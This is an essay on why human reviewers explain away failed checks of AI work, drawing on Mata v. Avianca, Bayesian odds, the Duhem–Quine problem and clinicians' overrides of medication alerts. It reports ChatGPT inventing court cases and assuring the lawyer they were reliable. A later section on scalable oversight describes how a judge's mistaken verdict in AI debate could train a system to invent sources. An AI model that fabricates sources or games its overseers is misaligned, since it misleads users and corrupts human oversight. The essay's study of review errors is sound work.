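# How human reviewers explain away failed checks of AI work

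## What happens when a check fails

Professional reviewers regularly find that work fails a check, such as when a cited source is missing or a column of figures does not add up. The reviewer can treat the failure as a sign that the work is wrong, or can think of a reason why sound work might fail the check, and carry on. Auditors, journal referees, doctors and programmers all sometimes do the second, and sometimes they are right to. The habit matters more now that AI systems produce text, code and research faster than anyone can read it. A 2023 New York court case documents one instance in unusual detail because the reviewer had to give his reasons under oath.

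### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with some thirty years in New York's state courts, wrote the response. He had little access to federal decisions through his firm's research service, Fastcase, so he asked ChatGPT, which he had never used professionally, for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. One of the cases it gave him, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, did not exist, although it came with a citation to a page in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, the printed series of federal appeals decisions.

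Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 22, 2023, describes what followed. The firm filed its response on March 1. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases it cited, and listed seven by name. Castel could not find them either, and on April 11 and 12 he ordered the firm to produce copies. On April 25 the firm submitted a set of decisions, several of which were only excerpts from ChatGPT, and said it could not find one case, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*. Schwartz did not admit that ChatGPT had made up cases until May 25, three weeks after Castel had threatened sanctions. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion.

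Schwartz had also looked for *Varghese* himself. He knew that free websites display a reported decision to anyone who enters its citation, but when he entered this one, he could not find the case. Castel could not tell from the testimony whether Schwartz searched before the March filing or only before the April one. Either way, Schwartz knew his search had failed when he put the case before the court, and he did not mention it.

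Asked why, he said he had not believed that the website could fabricate cases. He offered several possible explanations for Avianca's reply: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." He also told the court he thought ChatGPT was drawing on "some source I did not have access to" (Fortune, 2023). In a declaration that the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he said he had asked for the full opinions, received only a "brief excerpt" each time, and supposed that the program was picking out the relevant language for him.

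The citation alone was enough to refute the first of these reasons, because a decision with a page in the Federal Reporter is a published decision. Lee's live notes of the hearing, *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*, record Castel making this point to Schwartz, who said he was unfamiliar with federal cases. Anyone who opened volume 925 at the cited page would have found part of *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court. Schwartz conceded afterwards that he could have gone to a bar association library or to a colleague with a better database.

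Castel found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith, because he knew of facts that made it highly probable that *Varghese* and *Zicherman* did not exist and "consciously avoided confirming that fact". Castel also rejected Schwartz's claim that until May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing cases, and pointed to his shifting accounts of when he had asked the program whether *Varghese* was real. Schwartz faced sanctions, so he had good reason to prefer looking foolish to looking dishonest. His testimony therefore shows how he explained his reasoning, but does not prove what he believed in March or April. The evidence of his conduct is stronger, since he admitted the search and the filings are on record.

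### Checks and dispositions

Here, a check is any test of a claim whose result could count against it, such as looking up a citation, running a program's tests, or recomputing a total. A check fails when its result is not what one would expect if the claim were true. *Varghese* had a citation to a published volume, so a site that holds that volume should have displayed the case. Schwartz's lookup did not find it, so the check failed.

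His earlier searches on Fastcase were closer to an inconclusive check, one that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. He had access to so little federal material there that even a genuine appeals decision might not have turned up. Checks are often inconclusive because the reviewer lacks the skill, time or access to finish them, but the tool can also be the cause. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, gave the mathematics program MATLAB the statement that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The statement is true, because n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), and among three consecutive integers one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. MATLAB's direct test returned "Unable to prove", which reflects a limit of the test and is almost no evidence about whether the statement is true.

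A claim that an automatic checker cannot certify should not count as a failure. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces the numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the experiments behind them, found that a cautious automatic checker could certify 23% of the claims in a test sample, at over 90% precision. Most of the other claims were also traceable. The paper recommends passing uncertified claims to a human reviewer.

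After a check fails, a reviewer can reject the work, hold it for more evidence, or accept it. Schwartz accepted *Varghese* after his search failed to find it, though he could have left it out or waited until he had been to a library. The court had already given the firm an extra month to respond, and it gave the firm more time in April. Castel also searched for the decision without finding it, but he held it for more evidence. He ordered copies, and when they looked wrong, he asked the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided the case. The clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that its docket number belonged to another case.

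A benign explanation is a reason a check could fail even though the work is sound. Explaining away means accepting the work after a failed or inconclusive check because of a benign explanation that nobody has tested. The lack of a test matters most. A lawyer who suspects a misprint in a citation, corrects a digit and finds the case has also accepted something after a failed check, but has done nothing wrong, because finding the case confirmed the misprint. Schwartz had several explanations and tested none of them. If Castel was right about conscious avoidance, Schwartz used these explanations as pretexts and didn't believe them, but they were still untested.

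### Not checking, not noticing, explaining away

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the March filing under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style. *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) reports that Castel asked him whether he had read any of the cases, or done anything to make sure they existed, and that he answered no to both questions. LoDuca had no failed check to explain away in March because he had not made one. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than twenty-five years.

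LoDuca had done no checking two months earlier, but in late April he looked over the decisions attached to the second filing. By his own account, it never crossed his mind that they were bogus. He failed to notice that the text of *Varghese* opens with a claim for one man's wrongful death and turns, without explanation, into the complaint of another man whom an airline had bumped from an overbooked flight. He did notice that some decisions were incomplete, and the affidavit he was signing stated that *Zicherman* was missing. He explained this away as a limit of the database Schwartz had available, asked no questions, and signed.

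Judge Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, so he could sanction them without distinguishing between skipping a check and explaining away a failed one. That distinction matters for preventing similar cases. An instruction to check every citation might have stopped LoDuca in March, but it would have done little to stop Schwartz, who had looked the case up and failed to find it.

A person can accept an incorrect AI output by never looking at it, by looking and missing the error, or by seeing the error and deciding it is harmless. Research on how people use AI tends to group these together, usually under the term overreliance, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as accepting an incorrect AI output. A measured rate of overreliance therefore does not show how often each one happens.

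*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. They classified each missed nodule by how much the clinician had looked at it. A miss was a search error if the clinician never looked at the nodule, a recognition error if they looked only briefly, and a decision error if they looked long or repeatedly but still did not report it. These made up about 30%, 25% and 45% of misses, respectively. So in the largest group of misses, something had caught the clinician's attention.

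The parallel is loose. Length of gaze is only a proxy for what the radiologists were thinking, and the review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* objects that a single cut-off time is used to separate recognition errors from decision errors, although some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Looking hard at a shadow is also less definite than entering a citation and getting nothing back. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that reviewers who let errors through were inattentive, although inattention does happen. In another study Wu and Wolfe describe, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan, though their eyes had rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

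### Why an innocent reason is always available

Eigner and colleagues break every check into three objects: the claim the author states, the artefact the reviewer runs or looks up, and the verdict that comes back. They are concerned with checks that pass. A computer can correctly prove a formula that is not quite the theorem in the paper, so a sound verdict on the artefact may be no evidence for the claim. Either link, from claim to artefact or from artefact to verdict, can also produce a failure.

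One of their worked examples shows a fault in the first link. The claim is that the largest value of f(x) = xe⁻ˣ, for x from 0 upwards, is 0.37. The derivative is (1 − x)e⁻ˣ, which is zero at x = 1, and the maximum there is 1/e, or 0.36788 to five places. If the artefact states that the maximum equals exactly 37/100, the verdict is "refuted". If it states that the maximum lies between 0.365 and 0.375, following the usual rounding rule, the verdict is "proved". The mathematics is the same in both runs. Whether the author made an error depends on what the author meant by 0.37, which no tool can settle.

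The second link broke in an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). An AI reviewer was using a lookup tool to check short financial briefs against company filings. The lookups kept failing for three of the companies, even though their filings were available, because the companies' names contained a no-break space. This character looks like an ordinary space on screen, but computers treat it as a different one.

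For *Varghese*, the claim was that a federal appeals court had decided such a case, the artefact was a citation typed into a particular website, and the verdict was that nothing matched. A misprint in the citation would have broken the link between claim and artefact, and a gap in the website's collection would have broken the link between artefact and verdict. ChatGPT had placed the other missing case, *Zicherman*, at 516 F.3d 1237, where it does not exist. But the Supreme Court did decide a *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, reported at 516 U.S. 217. A charitable reader could well have concluded that the citation was garbled and pointed to the real case as support. They would have had to read that case to learn that it is about damages under an older treaty and does not discuss the bankruptcy question.

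Philosophers of science know this problem from the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis predicts a result only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about instruments and surroundings. If the result does not appear, logic shows that the hypothesis or at least one assumption is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the deviation.

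A reviewer who wants an innocent reason for a failed check can always find one, whether the work is good or bad, so thinking of one is no evidence that the work is sound. Astronomers proposed unseen planets to explain irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, and they had to look for both planets to learn that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not.

Reviewers explain away failed checks in four main ways. They may decide that the check is at fault, as Schwartz did when he supposed that access was difficult. They may accept the author's explanation for the failure; in his first affidavit, Schwartz (2023) said in his defence that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of what it gave him. They may admit a fault but treat it as isolated, one bad citation among good ones. The fourth and weakest explanation is that nothing contradicts the claim, which the reviewer counts in its favour even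 though the check did not confirm it.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge assesses their arguments rather than the underlying task (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). These methods remain largely experimental. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) know of no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

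When two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, the judge's verdict decides which output is approved or rewarded. If one system shows that its opponent's source does not exist, but the judge decides the source is probably just hard to find, the invented source wins the argument, and training on that verdict rewards inventing sources. Schwartz dismissed a similar warning from Avianca's lawyers, who named the cases they could not find in a five-page reply. He told the court he had thought the cases might be unpublished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists as an open research problem how to keep oversight reliable when the people involved make systematic errors.

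## When an innocent explanation is the right conclusion

A reviewer who can't find a cited source and decides it is probably just hard to find may well be right. When errors are rare and the check is crude, most of the work that fails is sound. A reviewer can use probability theory to work out when this is the case.

### How much one failure should count

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds. The odds that the work is wrong after a failed check equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often wrong work fails the check divided by how often sound work fails it:

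odds after failure = odds before × P(fails | wrong) / P(fails | sound)

Suppose 5% of an AI system's outputs are wrong, and a check fails on 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong and 45 of those fail, while 950 are sound and 95 of those fail. Of the 140 failures, 45, or 32%, come from wrong outputs. A reviewer who attributes one of these failures to an innocent cause will therefore be right about two times in three.

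The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If 20% of outputs were wrong, a single failed check would mean a 69% chance that the output was wrong. If 5% were wrong but the check failed only 1% of sound outputs, that chance would be 83%. A reviewer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the work's error rate and the check's false-alarm rate before calling an innocent explanation likely.

What a second check of the same quality adds depends on whether it could fail for the same reason as the first.

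| Results so far | Odds of error | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One failure | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Two independent failures | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| Two failures with one shared cause | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| One failure, then an independent pass | 1 to 19 | 5% |

If the cause of the first failure was certain to make the second check fail too, the second failure is equally likely for wrong and for sound work. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance of error stays at 32%. When the AI reviewer's lookups kept failing on an invisible character in three company names, a hundred failed lookups were no more evidence of error than one. Many cases lie in between. If sound work that has failed once fails again half the time, the second likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the chance of error rises to 46%.

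In *Mata v. Avianca* the failed searches were much closer to independent. A gap in the free website that Schwartz used could explain why he did not find *Varghese*, but not why Avianca's lawyers and Judge Castel also failed to find it.

### Rejecting work that is probably sound

At 32%, the reviewer should believe that the work is sound, but that doesn't mean the reviewer should accept it. The reviewer has to turn a degree of belief into a yes-or-no decision, and *Rational decision making in medicine* links the two with a threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. Pauker and Kassirer worked out such a threshold for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient and have no further test available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to tuberculosis.

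The reasoning carries over to reviewing. If the work has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of accepting bad work. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of rejecting good work. The two are equal when

p = cost of rejecting good work / (cost of rejecting good work + cost of accepting bad work)

If accepting bad work does ten times as much harm as rejecting good work, a reviewer should reject an output when the chance that it is bad exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An unchecked output has a 5% chance of being bad, so a reviewer with no check available should accept it. After one failed check, that chance rises to 32%, and the reviewer should reject the output even though it is probably sound. If rejecting one good output does one unit of harm, accepting all 140 outputs that failed would do 450 units (10 for each of the 45 bad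 ones), and rejecting them all would do 95 (one for each good one).

The ten-to-one ratio is a judgement about consequences, and other settings call for other ratios. If wrongly accepting work and wrongly rejecting it are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, so accepting at 32% is correct. When the verdict also trains an AI system, accepting bad work does harm beyond the single output.

A reviewer can often hold the work and check it again before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for a doctor who can still order a test. The test can change the decision only between them, because below the lower one even a bad result would leave the probability of disease too low to act on, and above the upper one even a good result would leave it too high to ignore. With the costs and error rates already given, a second independent check can change the reviewer's decision when the chance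 of error is between about 1% and 47%. At 32%, the reviewer should therefore hold the work and run the check, then accept the work if it passes (which lowers the chance of error to 5%) and reject it if it fails (which raises the chance to 81%). Treating the 140 failures this way costs about 55 units instead of 95, so the second check is worthwhile if it costs less than about 0.29 of a unit per output.

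Doctors set their own thresholds far above the calculated ones. In the surveys that de Rooij and colleagues review, the calculated threshold for treating one form of lung tuberculosis is around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. In a survey of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, while the threshold calculated from their own estimates was 2.8%, or 11.9% with cost and regret included. Their estimates of the individual risks gave much the same threshold as the published figures, so the gap seems to arise when doctors combine the risks into a single decision.

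Like doctors deciding whether to treat a patient on uncertain evidence, reviewers deciding whether to reject work may wait for more evidence than the consequences of a mistake warrant. This is only an analogy, and the calculated treatment thresholds leave out things a doctor may reasonably weigh, such as the strain on a crowded clinic. Doctors do respond to the stakes. In a South African study using invented cases of patients with HIV, doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% for an unstable inpatient with possible tuberculosis outside the brain and about 80% for a stable one.

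### Explaining away in probability theory

In probability theory, "explaining away" names a sound inference. *Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes it as a pattern in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an imaginary island where three kinds of mosquito carry the same fever. A patient with the fever has some reason to suspect a bite from each kind. If a test confirms an infected bite from one kind, bites from the others become less likely, and if it rules that kind out, they become more likely.

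A failed check can have the same structure, with an error in the work and a fault in the lookup as the competing causes. Suppose all false alarms come from a fault that affects 10% of lookups, for correct and incorrect work alike, and always makes the lookup fail. Of the 140 failures in every 1,000 outputs, 100 involve the fault, and only 5 of those 100 outputs are wrong. The 40 outputs that failed without the fault are all wrong. A reviewer who finds that the lookup was faulty can lower the chance of error from 32% to 5%, while one who finds that it worked properly should raise it to 100%.

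When reviewers explain away a failed check in the everyday sense, they don't find out whether the check was faulty. The 32% already allows for a faulty check, because the calculation started from a 10% false-alarm rate. A reviewer who lowers the figure again because a particular fault has come to mind counts the same possibility twice.

When a reviewer confirms that a check was faulty, the chance that the work contains an error falls only to what it was before the check. Cruz and colleagues describe this as the limiting case, in which the known cause is enough on its own to produce the effect. The check was worthless, so the work is still unchecked. If the chance of error was above the threshold for rejection beforehand, the confirmed fault is a reason to repeat the check.

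Wellman and Henrion also point out that confirming one cause sometimes makes the other more likely. If two kinds of mosquito rarely bite but almost always bite together, evidence that one has bitten is evidence that the other has too. Misprints and real errors may also occur together in careless work. A reader who confirms that a citation was misprinted has found the source, but may also have slightly more reason to doubt the rest of the document.

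People make the technical inference in experiments, but they often adjust less than the calculation requires. Experimenters tell participants that the other cause is present, while a reviewer who explains away a failure doesn't know that, so these results don't show that reviewers are too strict.

### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

Duhem argued that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false, but he limited this argument to physics. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all beliefs about the world, which in his view can only be tested together. According to the resulting Duhem–Quine thesis, anyone can keep a favoured claim after a failed prediction by giving up an auxiliary assumption, a background assumption that connects the claim to what people observe. In the search for *Varghese*, the auxiliary assumptions were that the citation was accurate and the website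 was complete.

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that this resistance to bad news can be rational. He uses a formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens for a failure that shows only that a central claim h and an auxiliary a cannot both be true:

P(h | failure) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Suppose a check has a 90% chance of working, and a piece of work fails it. A reviewer who was 95% confident that the work was sound should still be 66% confident, while a reviewer who was 50% confident should drop to 9%. The calculation assumes that wrong work always fails, even when the check is broken, which is why the first reviewer's estimate of the chance that the work is wrong rises to 34% and not 32%. The first reviewer mainly blames the check and the second mainly blames the work, and both have updated correctly. If the check had a 99% chance of working,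 the first reviewer's confidence would drop to 16%.

On this view, a failed check counts for less against a source with a good record. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but in each case the experts who had set the problem found a subtle error in their own solution, and the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. If the error rate is 2% and a check fails on 90% of wrong work and 10% of sound work, a single failure leaves about one chance in six that the answer is wrong. An innocent explanation is therefore much more likely, but the chance of error is still above the 9% threshold, so the experts had good reason to recheck their solutions before changing the mark.

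Gershman's argument holds only if people believe that few auxiliary hypotheses are plausible and that each would make the failure almost certain. He cites evidence that people often think this way. When four-year-olds see a cause work only some of the time, they infer that a hidden second cause sometimes blocks it. In an experiment by Gershman and colleagues, participants chose between two mines in search of gold. In one condition they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced a mine's contents with rocks, and in the other that a tycoon sometimes replaced them with gold. They never knew when this had happened. Participants learned less from finding rocks when the bandit might have put them there, as Bayes' rule requires. They also gave more weight to good news overall, which the rule does not require.

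Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, objects that the Bayesian reconstruction does not solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame. She argues that scientists regularly solve it by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. The example of the two reviewers supports her. Each can use the formula to divide the blame given their starting opinions, but they would have to examine the check itself to find out who is right.

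*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) raises a different objection to Bayesian theories of the brain in general. It argues that when data do not fit, defenders of these theories change the assumed prior beliefs afterwards, so no result ever counts against the theory. Gershman had already answered a version of this charge. He argued that once an experimenter has measured or imposed a person's prior beliefs and likelihoods, Bayes' rule permits only one conclusion, and the person's judgement may fail to match it. In such experiments, people typically use both their prior beliefs and the likelihoods but weight them imperfectly. He also concedes that nobody had systematically tested his account of auxiliary hypotheses, and that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same observations. His paper shows that keeping a belief after a failed test can be rational, but not how often it is.

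### Tests of an innocent explanation

The dispute over priors suggests asking, for any innocent explanation, whether the reviewer had estimated its probability before the check failed. The failure properly makes a fault more probable. In the lookup example, the probability rises from 10% to 71%, since 100 of the 140 failures involve the fault. But the reviewer cannot also decide, after seeing an unwelcome result, that faults were more common than 10% to begin with. *When Rituals Fail* (2025) discusses believers who blame a failed rainmaking ritual on someone in the community breaking a taboo. If they had not estimated beforehand how often people break taboos, they can make that explanation as likely as they need it to be.

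An explanation should also predict something besides the failure it was invented for. If the website had a gap at volume 925, other decisions from that volume should have been missing too. If *Varghese* had a misprinted citation, the case should have turned up under its name or at a similar number. Schwartz's suggestion that "access is difficult to get" fits almost any failed search, so it leaves little to check. A psychology paper, *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect*, explains a failed prediction more openly. Its data supported four of five hypotheses, and it blames faulty auxiliary assumptions for the fifth because the underlying theories had done well before. It adds that the blame would shift back to the theories if later research supported those assumptions, or if the theories made wrong predictions when combined with different ones.

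A prediction is of little use until someone checks it. In the 1920s Pettersson's assistants counted flashes on a screen, which they took as signs of charged particles, but Rutherford's assistants saw none in similar experiments. Gershman recounts that James Chadwick settled the matter by showing that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could have been there. Some physicists doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light. Science News' *These are science's Top 10 erroneous results* recounts that in 2012 the research team traced the measurement to a loose cable that had put the experiment's clocks out of step.

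*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of explanation on six sets of physics problems used to measure AI systems. Low scores on these sets did not match physicists' experience of the systems, which gave them reason to suspect the marking. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors in their own subfields. They attributed 194 to defective questions or reference answers, 95 to graders that had rejected correct answers, and only 19 to the AI. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The physicists could conclude that the check was at fault in about 94% of the cases because they had examined each one.

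Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings at three molecular biology laboratories. The meetings covered 417 results, of which 223 contradicted the scientists' expectations. The scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223. Interviews suggested that they did so because they knew how often experimental methods go wrong. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of those recurred. They then offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of the recurring results and blamed the method for the other 33. The scientists usually began with an innocent explanation, but in most cases they did further work that could show it was wrong.

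A reviewer who cannot run a test straight away can leave a failed check unexplained. In *I Defy the Data!*, Yudkowsky (2007) recommends admitting that a result contradicts one's theory, keeping the theory anyway, and calling for a replication. He did this with a study in which in-vitro fertilisation succeeded for 50% of patients whom strangers had prayed for and 25% of the others. He did not guess what had gone wrong, and later heard that the study had been retracted. He allows this response to one contrary experiment but not to several, which makes sense because several independent failures are less likely than one to all have innocent explanations. For a reviewer, this response is closer to holding the work than to accepting it, because it treats the failure as unresolved.

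Finally, the reviewer can ask whether they would have accepted the same explanation for work they hoped to reject. The biologists would often have failed this test. Fugelsang and colleagues found that expected results typically led straight to the next experiment, though a wrong incubation temperature can produce an expected result as easily as a surprising one. The physics audit was similarly lopsided. For four of the six problem sets, the physicists looked only at questions that an AI system had failed on every attempt, so they could not have found wrong answers that the graders had passed. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* (Jeng, 2005) collects cases in which physicists' beliefs biased their observations, experiments and calculations towards the expected result.

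Treating welcome and unwelcome evidence differently is sometimes justified. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not, and each group became more convinced of its own view. Gershman cites later work showing that this could be rational for readers who believed that researchers distort their findings. A reader can defend the difference in treatment if they already had evidence of such distortion, but not if they began to suspect it only on reaching the unwelcome study. A reviewer can avoid this problem by deciding what a failed check will mean before learning which side the work supports.

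## Blaming the check

The most direct innocent explanation for a failed check is that the check is faulty, as Schwartz supposed when he couldn't find *Varghese* on a website. The best measurements of how often people give this explanation come from medication alerts, because prescribing software logs each warning, the clinician's response and sometimes the reason for it. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares it with the patient's record and a library of rules. It displays an alert if, say, the new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert by placing the order anyway.

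### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) gathered 23 studies of overrides, in which the average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. One of the studies covered about two million outpatient medication orders, which set off 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of these, or 52.6%. The study's researchers examined 600 of the overrides and judged 53% of them appropriate, with rates ranging from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts.

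Another study in the review followed inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital for three years. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides studied were appropriate, but the share again depended on the type of alert. It was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 2.2% for suggestions to change a drug because of the patient's kidneys.

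To judge an override, researchers typically write criteria for each alert type, drawing on guidelines, earlier studies and clinical experience, and then have pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart. An allergy override might count as appropriate if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Poly and colleagues report excellent agreement between raters, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Close agreement shows that the raters applied their criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient. For interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% in one study to 95% in another. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) reported the 0%, based on 15 overrides. Its raters counted an override as inappropriate if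 the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely.

These ratings also measure whether the override was defensible, not whether the clinician had grounds for it. If a doctor dismisses an allergy alert without reading it, and the patient happens to tolerate the drug, the override counts as appropriate. The figures therefore roughly indicate how often "this alert doesn't matter" was true, but not how often anyone had checked.

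False alarms only partly explain bad overrides. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied primary care practices where a committee had pruned the drug interaction rules to reduce false alarms. The alerts studied warned of interactions likely to cause serious injury, yet clinicians overrode 60.2% of them. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 158 (32%) inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and others at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Because the sample came only from the most frequent overriders, the 32% does not describe a typical prescriber.

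### What a reason from a menu records

Many systems ask the clinician to pick a reason for the override from a list. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected a year of these choices from ten US sites. Clinicians had overridden 91% of some 3.1 million interaction alerts and given a reason for about two million of the overrides. The sites offered 177 different reasons between them, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories. The three largest account for 78% of the recorded reasons:

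| Category | Share of recorded reasons | Attitude to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | Accepts it and promises to manage the risk |
| Not clinically significant | 20% | Rejects it as wrong or unimportant |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% | Accepts it and proceeds anyway |

Only the middle category blames the check, with menu entries such as "Inaccurate warning" and "This alert is NOT useful". A doctor who decides that the benefit outweighs the risk accepts the alert's warning about the danger, so is not explaining it away. Taken at face value, the recorded reasons suggest that around a fifth of these overrides rest on a fault in the alert. However, a single site supplied two-thirds of those reasons, so the shares largely reflect what that site put on its list of 16.

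The reasons clinicians select or type may not show why they overrode an alert. Half of the 177 menu reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions, mostly because sites used one list for every kind of alert. Clinicians still picked these reasons 84,911 times, answering interaction alerts with entries such as "Patient is NOT pregnant". Wright and colleagues suspect that many people choose the top item, or any item, to get on with the order. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 68% of the typed explanations in two Saudi hospitals were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". The most common menu choice there, at 43% of all overridden alerts, was "physician approved override", which restates the decision without giving a reason.

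A reason that predicts something can be compared with what happened next, as Slight and colleagues did by reading charts. In 121 otherwise appropriate overrides, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the monitoring took place in only 43. Where the clinician had chosen "patient has already tolerated combination", the researchers checked whether the patient had been on the newer drug for at least five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose). The patient had in 63 of 78 cases. "Already tolerated" was thus mostly true and "will monitor" mostly false, a difference that a log of the reasons alone would not show. Overall, 214 of the 496 overrides both met the researchers' criteria for appropriateness and were backed by the action or evidence that the reason called for.

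Overriding an alert as an "inaccurate warning" is the plainest case of blaming the check, and clinicians seem to have chosen that reason deliberately. In the 2018 study of the phrase in six intensive care units, they chose it for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Even the resident who used it most gave other reasons, or none, for 61% of their overrides, which suggests that it was not just the easiest button to press. The raters examined 93 cases and judged the override appropriate in 61, including 40 of 48 allergy alerts. One such alert fired because the patient's recorded heparin allergy matched the saline in an unrelated infusion. The raters judged none of the 15 overrides of interaction alerts appropriate. Those alerts mostly concerned drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, and the researchers suggest that doctors may have thought the warning didn't apply because intensive care patients are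 closely monitored. If so, the doctors called the warning inaccurate when they meant that they could manage the danger.

The clinicians usually did not fix the faults they found. Of the 48 allergy entries behind these alerts, staff corrected one during the patient's stay, so the others could set off the same alert at the next order. Some alerts do malfunction in ways that can be confirmed and repaired. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one, meant for emergency department staff, that fired by accident whenever an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record. If a reviewer believes a check is broken but only clicks past the alert, without telling the people who maintain it, nobody else gets the chance to test that belief.

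### From false alarms to habit

Sound reasoning from experience can lead a doctor to dismiss alerts in general. The doctor learns, often correctly, that most alerts of a certain kind are wrong, and reasonably infers that the next one is probably wrong too if nothing sets it apart. The doctor goes wrong by no longer looking for what might set it apart, or by extending the lesson to other kinds of alert without evidence that they are usually wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes the end result as a form of automatism, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss ones that could have prevented harm.

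By then the doctor may be closing alerts without reading them, and so without noticing any problem to explain away. An override log records the same click whether or not the doctor read the alert. One analysis of screen times found that most alerts stayed open for less than three seconds, which is long enough to recognise a familiar warning but too short to look anything up in the chart.

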